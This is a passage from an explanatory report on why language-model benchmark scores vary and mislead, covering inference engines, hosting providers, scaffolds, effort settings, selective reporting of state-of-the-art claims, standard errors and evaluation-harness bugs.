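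As with paraphrases, more answers changed than the averages suggest. On MMLU, more than 5% of Llama's answers switched between right and wrong in 14 of the 16 combinations of software and mode, compared with only four for Gemma.

The variance between engines rose from 0.00074 with greedy decoding to 0.00190 with default settings, so the engine itself accounts for roughly 39% of the variation under the defaults. The rest comes from sampling and from settings that evaluators could match. One such setting is the maximum answer length, which defaults to 16 tokens in vLLM, 20 in Transformers and unlimited in Ollama. Sixteen tokens are about a dozen words, so a model that begins by restating the question may be cut off before it answers.

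The choice of engine affects larger models' scores too. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with Transformers on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, using greedy decoding, identical prompts and the same kind of GPU. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama.

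Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain much of that gap. It added a start-of-text token to the prompt even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing the token raised the score by 7 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. This is a poor setting for mathematics because solutions have to repeat the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the score by almost 12 points.

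Matching the settings doesn't remove every difference, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Engines split up sums in different ways to save time, so they get slightly different token probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

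These rounding effects have no consistent direction. One engine, LMDeploy, chose arbitrarily between exactly tied tokens. When Pape and colleagues made it follow the same tie-breaking rule as Transformers, the DeepSeek model's GPQA Diamond score fell by 3.5 points, or seven questions.

In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as they did with Transformers. In the other, a model that had led by 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond trailed by half a point. But most of the gaps between the five models were large, and developers often claim progress based on much smaller ones. Readers often can't check which engine a paper used. Of 2,257 papers that ran models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

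### The company that hosts the model

Large open models need expensive hardware, so many evaluators send their questions to a company that hosts the model. The host chooses the engine and many of its settings, and may compress the weights to save money.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each of several hosts on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that the median score was 93.3% (28 problems) at six hosts, 83.3% (25) at Amazon and 80.0% (24) at Microsoft's Azure. Another host scored 36.7%, but it serves heavily compressed models, so it was arguably running a different model.

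A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting. Artificial Analysis had requested high effort, but Azure ran every request at medium. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

Epoch AI found more faults when it ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or unfinished answers, or allowed less output than advertised. One route to Amazon's service lost the effort setting, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts handled the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators because people most want scores for new models.

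Epoch retried each question up to three times, then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. This made sense for a test of hosts, but Epoch doesn't normally publish a model's score until it has resolved such errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the host DeepInfra failed 31.6% of requests in tests of speed and reliability. If a model would otherwise score 80%, counting that many failures as wrong without retries would lower its score to 55%. With three retries, the score would be 79%, because only 1% of questions would be lost if each request failed independently. But failures caused by heavy traffic tend to come together, so retries may help less than this.

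Scores still differed between hosts in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that compares each host with a reference copy of the model, which it runs itself from the official weights. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the strictest output limits got half the reference score or less on a set of hard academic questions. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on a tool-use test, compared with 37% for the reference, because they handled the model's tool calls differently. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference.

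By November 2026, more than a year after the release of gpt-oss-120b, its 15 hosts scored between 78% and 104% of the reference accuracy. A host can exceed 100% by chance. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the host's score and the reference. The results apply only to the day of the test, since a host can change its software at any time.

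### Rerunning HELM

HELM publishes each model's answer to every question, so other researchers can check a rerun against the original item by item. In *Every Eval Ever*, a project to store evaluation results in one format, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) did this for three older models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks.

In three of the 42 comparisons, the original run and the rerun had no questions in common. All three were on Entity-Matching, where a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. HELM's code puts the listings in a table and picks 1,000 pairs at random, using a fixed seed so that every run picks the same row numbers. But a newer version of pandas, the library that builds the table, put the rows in a different order, so the same row numbers led to different products. The question numbers still matched, so comparing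 the runs by number would not have revealed the change.

On matching questions, the official records and the rerun differed most for Pythia on a test of logical reasoning. In the official records, Pythia's answers were empty and scored zero. The model had written something each time, but it had started with a line break. HELM's settings treated a line break as the end of the answer, so the software cut off everything after it. In the rerun, the same model gave non-empty answers and got a low score above zero. The original run had used a hosting company, Together AI, while the rerun used Transformers on the researchers' own hardware. A similar fault had spoiled DROP's scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

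On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores on individual items agreed. This benchmark uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is expected. If a model answers an item correctly with probability p, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% for p = 50% and 92% for p = 4%, so agreement can be high because the model nearly always fails.

Smaller disagreements remained on other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspect the inference software caused them, but they couldn't rule out differences in the weights, the numerical precision or the way the text was split into tokens.

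### Effort, limits and tools

A model's effort setting can matter as much as the choice of host. Azure's mistake in effect compared two effort levels, and the model scored about 13 points higher on AIME at high effort, assuming the software update changed nothing else that mattered. More effort doesn't always help, as o3's DROP scores showed.

Some leaderboards now show the effort level next to each score. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) published results for Senior SWE-Bench, a software engineering benchmark, with a chart of each leading model at every available effort level. Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks in a single attempt. Snorkel describes this as a 40% improvement on Claude Opus 4.8, a relative figure which implies that the older model solved about 44%. The leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at "high" and Claude Opus 4.8 at "max", while two OpenAI models are at "xhigh". These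 names don't correspond to fixed amounts of computation, so "high" for one model may involve more reasoning than "xhigh" for another.

The output limit is the maximum number of tokens a model may write, usually including its reasoning. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer and gets no credit. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs a limit above 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, and dropped the hosts that allowed less.

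Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems with no token limit. A quarter of the problems take it more than 32,000 tokens, and it solves 60% of those. A 32,000-token limit would therefore lower its score by 15 points, to 65%. Another model that solves 75% of the problems, always using fewer than 32,000 tokens, would still score 75% and rank higher.

Agents also have limits on time, memory and processing power, because they run programs. If an agent's program needs more memory than the test allows, the system may shut it down, and the agent fails the task for a reason unrelated to its code. According to a summary by ZenML, Anthropic tried six levels of resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and found a 6-point gap in scores. Terminal-Bench's developers later used the same method to set new limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

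Technical problems can remove tasks from a benchmark. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

Access to tools changes the task. A model that can run Python can use it for arithmetic, and one that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there, so evaluators have to keep a list of blocked websites up to date. Extra tools can also hurt performance. The software company Vercel reported that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to 2, although a company's test of its own product is weak evidence about other agents.

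### Scaffolds

A scaffold combines many of these choices. It supplies the instructions and tools, selects which parts of the earlier work the model sees at each step, and determines what happens after an error. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A rise in Epoch's scores around that date therefore isn't necessarily due to better models.

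Scaffolds also change scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other with the standard scaffold, about half of that 9.5-point difference. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that scaffolds matter.

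In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold could not recover from errors. The improved one gave the model a shorter, more relevant context and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
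|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. A different model ranked first in each scaffold. Zhang and colleagues checked nine times whether two models kept the same order when the scaffold changed, and the order reversed six times.

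The reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. If the three models were equally good and luck decided their order in each scaffold, about half of the nine comparisons would still show a reversal. The evidence that scaffolds affect scores is stronger, because all three models improved at each step. But Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores and scaffolds of very different quality, so the experiment doesn't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

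The effect may also shrink as models improve, since Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed seven models with scores between 95% and 97%, all using mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. A more elaborate one could add at most 5 points to any of them. This is weak evidence about harder work, however, because OpenAI had already concluded that the benchmark had become uninformative due to flaws in its design and models' earlier exposure to its problems.

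Changing the scaffold doesn't always change the score. Batzner and colleagues' collection includes results from CocoaBench, a test of general digital tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% on it with OpenAI's Codex and the same with another scaffold, OpenClaw, though the Codex run cost about a third less. With CocoaBench's own scaffold, the model scored 36.6% and cost more than with either.

Their collection also has a much larger difference, from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers.

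| Model | CORE-Agent scaffold | Claude Code scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the score of Anthropic's newer model by almost 36 points and lowered the older one's by 9. Judging by the CORE-Agent scores alone, the newer model would seem worse at this work than its predecessor. As with the three ways of scoring MMLU, no fixed correction could reconcile the two sets of scores.

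## Claims of state-of-the-art results

A result is state of the art if it is the best known on a benchmark at the time. To claim one, a developer usually tests its new model, copies rivals' scores from their reports or a public leaderboard, and puts all the scores in one table. The copied scores may come from tests that used a different prompt, number of attempts, grader or scaffold, or that differed in some other way that affects scores.

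Developers have reasons to copy rivals' published scores. Running rivals' models on dozens of benchmarks is expensive, and outsiders can't run the internal model versions behind some of the scores. A developer testing a rival's model may also set it up badly, so the rival's own figure can be fairer to use. But the comparison is fair only if both scores come from nearly the same method.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

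In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. On its product page, Google compared the model's score of 90.0% with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4, which it called the previous state of the art. Google warned in a footnote that evaluations of the earlier models used different prompting techniques.

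GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were tested on MMLU with very different prompting techniques. OpenAI reported its own figure of 86.4% for GPT-4, from a 5-shot prompt. Google tested Gemini Ultra with a new method that its technical report, *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), calls uncertainty-routed chain of thought.

1. The model answers each question 32 times, reasoning in writing each time.
2. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the most common one counts.
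3. If not, the software ignores all 32 and uses the answer that the model gives without reasoning.

Google set the threshold for "enough" agreement separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions. It also ran GPT-4 with the same method through OpenAI's public interface, so the scores in the technical report allow several comparisons between the two models.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
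|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% (from OpenAI) | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| One answer, greedy decoding | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Majority of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 reasoned answers with routing | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |
| Google's product page | 90.0% (32 answers with routing) | 86.4% (5-shot) | Gemini Ultra by 3.6 |

GPT-4 scores higher than Gemini Ultra when both models use any one of the first three methods. Gemini Ultra scores higher only with the method Google had just invented, and by a smaller margin than the product page implies.

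Routing helped Gemini Ultra so much because its majority vote and its direct answer were often right on different questions. The majority vote was right on 85% of the questions and the direct answer on 84%. If both were right on x percent, at least one was right on 85 + 84 − x percent. That total must be at least 90% for routing to reach 90%, so x was at most 79. Exactly one was therefore right on at least 11% of the questions, and the agreement threshold mostly selected the right one. For GPT-4, routing did not improve on the majority vote.

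The method is legitimate, and Google tuned it for both models. But few users will pay for 32 answers to one question, so the 5-shot and greedy scores better indicate what they would get. Anil and colleagues published all the numbers needed for this comparison in a table and an appendix. However, the product page omitted GPT-4's 87.3%, and the technical report's main text also gives 86.4% as the previous state of the art.

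Other rows of the same table have similar problems. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the text compares Gemini Ultra's 94.4% with GPT-4's earlier 92% "with the same prompting technique". According to the table, Gemini Ultra's score is a majority vote among 32 samples, while GPT-4's comes from extra training and a 5-shot prompt. On DROP, Gemini Ultra's F1 of 82.4 is 1.5 points above GPT-4's, but GPT-4 was given three solved examples and Gemini Ultra was given a "variable" number.

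Google did not always report its highest score. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it reported 87.8% for Gemini Ultra with ten solved examples in the prompt, far below GPT-4's 95.3%. After a hundred more training steps on web pages related to the benchmark's training set, the model scored 96.0% with one solved example, but Google decided not to use that figure in its comparison.

### What published scores leave out

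Google named its methods, but many published results don't make clear which metric they use. In *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2022) examined Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results from machine learning papers. In July 2020 the site had 812 names for metrics. The researchers merged synonyms and variants into 187 metrics, but couldn't match 271 names to any metric.

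Many entries listed only "ROUGE", without a variant. Others listed "ROUGE-1" but didn't specify recall, precision or F1, which were 71, 83 and 77 for the flood summary in the ROUGE section. Software and volunteers entered the names on the site, so some of the original papers may have been clearer. But Grusky's review of ROUGE papers found a similar lack of detail in the papers themselves. Blagec and colleagues recommend writing the full name, such as "ROUGE-1 F1 score", and citing the code used to compute the score.

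Run settings are missing even more often. In 2026, Reuel and colleagues audited about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a specific metric, and checked each for the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, these were only the temperature and the maximum output length. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing.

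Developers' own reports were the least complete. The database had both a first-party and a third-party score for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, the third-party records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the first-party records contained none. Some of these settings may appear in an appendix or footnote that was not entered in the database, but a reader comparing scores in the database would not see them.

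Most scores cannot be checked against another party's result. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. For the rest, Reuel and colleagues give two figures for how often the parties' results differed by more than 5%.

- Of the pairs that more than one party had reported, 7.2% showed a disagreement. This is about 65 of roughly 900 pairs.
- Of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model, 94 showed a disagreement, or 51.9%.

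The figures differ so much because they have different denominators. Two organizations can report results for the same model on the same benchmark but use different metrics or different subsets of the questions, so their scores can't be compared. If the 181 cases are the only ones with comparable scores, at least 700 of the 900 pairs could not have shown a disagreement. The 51.9% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often a second organization gets a clearly different score. However, it comes from a small sample, and organizations may be more likely to retest scores that look doubtful.

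The 5% threshold also doesn't account for sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each problem on a 30-problem test, two runs with the same setup would differ by at least two problems, or 6.7 points, about two thirds of the time. Each of those differences would count as a disagreement in the audit. Scores of 60% and 62% on all of MMLU would not, although a two-point gap over 14,000 questions is almost certainly not due to chance.

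### Footnotes in late 2026

Developers' tables now have more footnotes, but readers still can't always tell from them whether two scores are comparable. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both used Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a scientific investigation on a computer. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 74.6% for that model, 68.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 64.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

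According to Anthropic's notes, all scores are at each model's highest available effort unless otherwise marked in the table. OpenAI's footnote for GPT-6 Astra described its scores as the maximum at any effort setting. These rules can give different scores for the same model. If a model scores 70% at high effort and 66% at the highest setting, Anthropic's rule gives 66% and OpenAI's gives 70%. OpenAI's rule can never give the lower score, and it can also raise scores by chance, since the best of several runs is often a lucky one.

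It is unclear which rule produced the 68.1%, because the notes don't identify who ran GPT-6 Astra. They mention an internal run for only one benchmark, a robotics test, and refer to a separate system card for the methods. They don't give the number of attempts either. The table shows whether models had tools for two other benchmarks, but not for this one.

Scores in some other rows are less comparable than those in this one. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at "xhigh" effort and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort, so part of the 8-point gap may come from the difference in effort. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model scored 76.3% and OpenAI's scored 61%, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores are based on different tasks.

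The 76.3% score belongs to Claude Mythos 5.2, not Claude Fable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organizations can use Mythos. Their scores differ little on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Mythos scored 75.3%. Where safeguards affect more of the questions, The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without them describes a model the public can't use, but a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

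Eight days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI announced a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science for GPT-6.2 Astra, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra, Newsroom America reported. Adding 9 to the 68.1% in Anthropic's table gives about 77%, 2.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2. This estimate is right only if OpenAI also measured 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also put OpenAI first on the benchmark, and its ranking is better evidence than combining two companies' numbers because one organization tested the models.

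For Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra's score with Claude Fable 5.2's score on the public leaderboard and reported a lead of 5.5 points. OpenAI noted that the leaderboard had excluded nine of Claude Fable's tasks because a fallback model had handled them. If an exam had 100 tasks and a model passed 55 of the 91 that counted, its score would be 60.4%. With the other nine included, its score could be anywhere from 55% to 64%. The range would be narrower if the exam had more tasks.

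Some developers claim state-of-the-art results without naming a benchmark. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, described Google's model as having "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Readers can't check this without knowing which tests it refers to. Anthropic's table has no cybersecurity score for Gemini 4 Carbon, but it shows the model beating Claude Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

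### Publishing only the best result

A score can also mislead if the developer ran many tests and published only the best result. This is hard to detect from outside, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented it on Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's rating from these votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

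Singh and colleagues studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model in private and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Different voters rate each version on different prompts, so some versions get lucky. Suppose 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, meaning that luck typically moves it by about that much. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. With three versions, it will be about 8 points too high. In practice some versions really are better, and releasing the best one is sensible, but its published rating still includes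 luck that a rival who submitted only one model didn't benefit from.

The private tests also gave developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data, but it doesn't show that any developer did so.

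Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than rival models. They accept that there are good reasons for private testing, but recommend a public limit on the number of versions tested, such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. If all 27 scores were public, readers could at least see how far the best one was above the others.

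Most benchmarks have no site that records private runs. A developer can test a model on HumanEval at ten temperatures on its own computers and publish one score, and only its staff will know about the other nine.

### How much of a gap could be luck

Even a single honest run involves luck, because a benchmark is a sample of the questions its creators could have asked. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of similar questions. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the score on one question is 1 or 0 and has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the square root puts it back on the scale of the score:

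standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164) ≈ 2.3 points. The same score on MMLU has a standard error of 0.25 points, based on the 14,042 questions in the released test set (the original paper reports 14,079). A range of about two standard errors on either side of a score contains the true value roughly 95% of the time, so a HumanEval score of 90% is consistent with a true value from about 85% to 95%.

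When two models are tested on separate samples, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 times that of one score. The last column of the table shows how large the gap must be to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 90% | Gap needed between two models near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.3 points | 6.5 points |
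| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.1 points | 5.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.3 points | 3.7 points |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.25 points | 0.7 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't quite true of DROP, where several questions share a passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so the real standard error is larger than the formula gives.

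Many published leads are smaller than these gaps. Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 on MATH by 0.3 points. It led human experts on MMLU by 0.24 points, about one standard error, and the expert score was an estimate. For Terminal-Bench-Science, Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, quotes standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points from Anthropic's September 2026 results. In those results, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If the November scores have standard errors of about 4 points, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 5.7 points, only slightly less than Claude Fable 5.2's 6.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra.

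However, a small standard error doesn't make a comparison fair. The 3.6-point gap on Google's product page is more than nine times its standard error, too large to be luck in the choice of questions, but the difference in methods can explain it.

### Comparing answers item by item

The gaps in the table are calculated as if each model answered a different sample of questions. Models usually answer the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and much of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

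To make a paired comparison of two models, an evaluator needs each model's result on every question. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores, so the comparison depends only on b, the number of questions that only the first model got right, and c, the number that only the second got right.

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

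Suppose model A solves 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems (90.2%) and model B solves 140 (85.4%). How convincing this 4.9-point difference is depends on how many problems both models solve.

| | Similar strengths | Different strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Only A solves it | 10 problems | 22 problems |
| Only B solves it | 2 problems | 14 problems |
| Difference | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.1 points | 3.6 points |
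| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good | 4% | 24% |

In the first case, A wins 10 of the 12 problems on which the models differ, which would be unusual if the models were equally good. In the second, it wins 22 of 36, a split that would not be unusual for equally good models. The ordinary formula, which ignores pairing, gives the same standard error as in the second case, 3.6 points, so pairing does not help when the models' successes are unrelated. In practice pairing usually helps, because models tend to fail the same questions.

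The highest and lowest GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra differ by 3.4 points. Without pairing, that is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the two scores aren't clearly different. Comparing the models' answers question by question might show a clear difference. But a score copied from a rival's report comes without the individual answers, so a reader can't make the paired comparison, and neither can the developer unless it runs the rival's model itself.

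### Checking one claim

On the same product page, Google wrote that Gemini Ultra surpassed the state of the art in coding as well as text. One of the page's two coding results was for HumanEval, on which Gemini Ultra scored 74.4% and GPT-4 scored 67%.

Gemini Ultra scored 7.4 points higher than GPT-4 on HumanEval. Both models were tested on the same 164 problems, but these had been public since 2021, so either model might have seen solutions in training. For a second comparison, Google ran both models itself on Natural2Code, a set of similar problems that it had kept off the web. Gemini Ultra's lead there was 1 point (74.9% to 73.9%).

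Both scores also appear to be based on HumanEval's original tests. Google's table has no score for Gemini Ultra on Liu and colleagues' stricter tests, which lowered GPT-4's score by 12 points, so it's unclear whether Gemini Ultra would still lead on them.

The number of attempts is less certain. Both scores are labeled "0-shot", which means the prompt contained no solved examples. The label doesn't specify how many programs the model wrote per problem. Solving 122 of the 164 problems gives Gemini Ultra's 74.4%, which is consistent with one attempt each. GPT-4's 67.0% doesn't match any whole number of problems, since 110 would round to 67.1%. OpenAI may have averaged several attempts per problem or truncated the score instead of rounding it.

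The settings are the weakest part of the claim. Google used the version of Gemini Ultra trained to follow instructions, and copied GPT-4's score from OpenAI. According to the product page, Google ran GPT-4 itself only where no reported score existed. No temperature is given for either score. OpenAI's figure may also have been out of date, since Liu and colleagues measured 88.4% for GPT-4 that year.

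The standard error is 3.4 points for Gemini Ultra's score, 3.7 for GPT-4's, and 5.0 for the gap between them. Gemini Ultra's lead of 7.4 points is about 1.5 times the standard error of the gap, so chance could explain it. If GPT-4's score was really 88.4%, Gemini Ultra was 14 points behind, more than three times the standard error of that gap.

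## Shared software and reporting standards

Google and OpenAI could have made their HumanEval scores comparable in any of three ways. They could have run both models through the same code, which would have prevented many differences in testing. They could have published their settings in a standard form, which would have shown readers the differences without removing them. Or they could have released every program the models wrote, so that anyone could score both models again by a single rule.

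### Running every model through the same code

Hugging Face created the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 after its researchers found published scores nearly impossible to reproduce. Many scores came without code, or from prompts chosen to suit one model. For the leaderboard, Hugging Face ran every submitted model through EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness with the same questions and solved examples. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025, a month after regrading the MATH scores, because the benchmarks were becoming obsolete. Many of the results are still available in the Every Eval Ever database, where Batzner and colleagues count 27,444 results from Hugging Face, covering six benchmarks for each of 4,574 models.

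With a harness, teams don't have to write their own prompts and scoring code, but they still have some decisions to make. In lm-evaluation-harness, a file for each test sets the dataset, the prompt and the metrics, while the user chooses the model and the engine that runs it. HELM's staff also run the models and publish every prompt and response, but anyone who reruns a HELM test has to choose a host or hardware. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is designed for agents as well as simple questions. Each test combines a dataset, a series of steps for the model and a scorer, and Inspect logs all three along with the software versions, tools and limits. Inspect standardizes the form of a test more than its content, so two teams can still write different MMLU tests in it.

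The choices left to the user can change a score greatly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, describe a user who ran Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with two engines in lm-evaluation-harness. The model scored 61.5% with vLLM and 7.0% with Hugging Face's Transformers, because the two handled tokens and text generation differently. Users also found that OpenCompass and lm-evaluation-harness gave the same model different MMLU scores, because the two harnesses have different prompts and scoring rules. Zhao and colleagues found 57 actively maintained evaluation harnesses with at least 500 stars on GitHub, so readers can't tell which one a paper used if it mentions only "a standard harness".

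### Faults in shared code

Zhao and colleagues also classified 16,560 problems that users of these harnesses had reported on GitHub. Missing features accounted for 24.3%, poor documentation for 20.3% and missing checks on inputs or outputs for 17.2%. Only 8.3%, or about 1,370 reports, were about code that ran normally but calculated the wrong result.

That share is a poor measure of the damage scoring errors do. Zhao and colleagues counted a missing feature, which spoils no published results, the same as a scoring error, which can spoil thousands. People also report only the errors they notice, and a wrong score often looks plausible. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified most of the reports. Its labels matched the researchers' final labels on 89% of a sample. The two researchers who labelled that sample had at first agreed on only 78% of it.

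One of the errors was in Hugging Face's Evaluate library, in the code for intersection over union, a metric for how well a model outlines an object in an image. The metric divides the area the model marked correctly by the area covered by either the model's outline or the correct one. Suppose an object covers 80 pixels and a model marks 100, of which 60 are on the object. Together, the two outlines cover 120 pixels, so the score should be 60/120, or 50%. The faulty code left out the 40 pixels the model had marked wrongly and calculated 60/80, or 75%. With this error, a model that marked the whole image would score 100%.

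lm-evaluation-harness gave Llama 3.1 8B ROUGE-L scores close to 1 on every summarization task in the LongBench benchmark. A user discovered the error only after comparing the scores with those in published papers.

Zhao and colleagues recommend two kinds of test to catch such errors. Developers can run two independently written versions of a metric on the same answers and investigate any difference. They can also check rules that any correct version must satisfy, for example that replacing a summary with the reference never lowers its ROUGE score. Developers have to choose these rules well, because code that gave every summary a score near 1 could pass that check, though it would fail one requiring an unrelated text to score low.

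Many harnesses also lack features that would help users interpret or repeat a result. Only 13 of the 57 calculate the uncertainty of a score, and five can warn users when a score drops between runs. Twelve offer a container image, which packages the harness with fixed versions of the libraries it needs. A change in pandas gave HELM's original run and its rerun different questions, and using the same image for both runs would have prevented this.

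### A description that travels with the score

Machine translation researchers faced the same problem with BLEU, a metric whose result depends on settings such as how the software splits text into words. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used configurations. Post's program, sacreBLEU, can download a standard test set, splits the text itself, and prints a version string with the score, such as:

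`BLEU+case.mixed+lang.en-de+numrefs.1+smooth.exp+test.wmt17+tok.13a+version.1.2.12`

The sacreBLEU string shows that the program kept capital letters and scored English-to-German translations against one reference each. It also identifies the smoothing method, the test set, the method of splitting words and the software version. A researcher only has to copy the string into the paper. sacreBLEU became widely used in translation research, whereas only 5% of the ROUGE papers that Grusky reviewed listed their settings. But the string describes only how the metric was calculated. For a language model, readers would also need to know how the output was produced, including such details as the prompt, the temperature and the engine.

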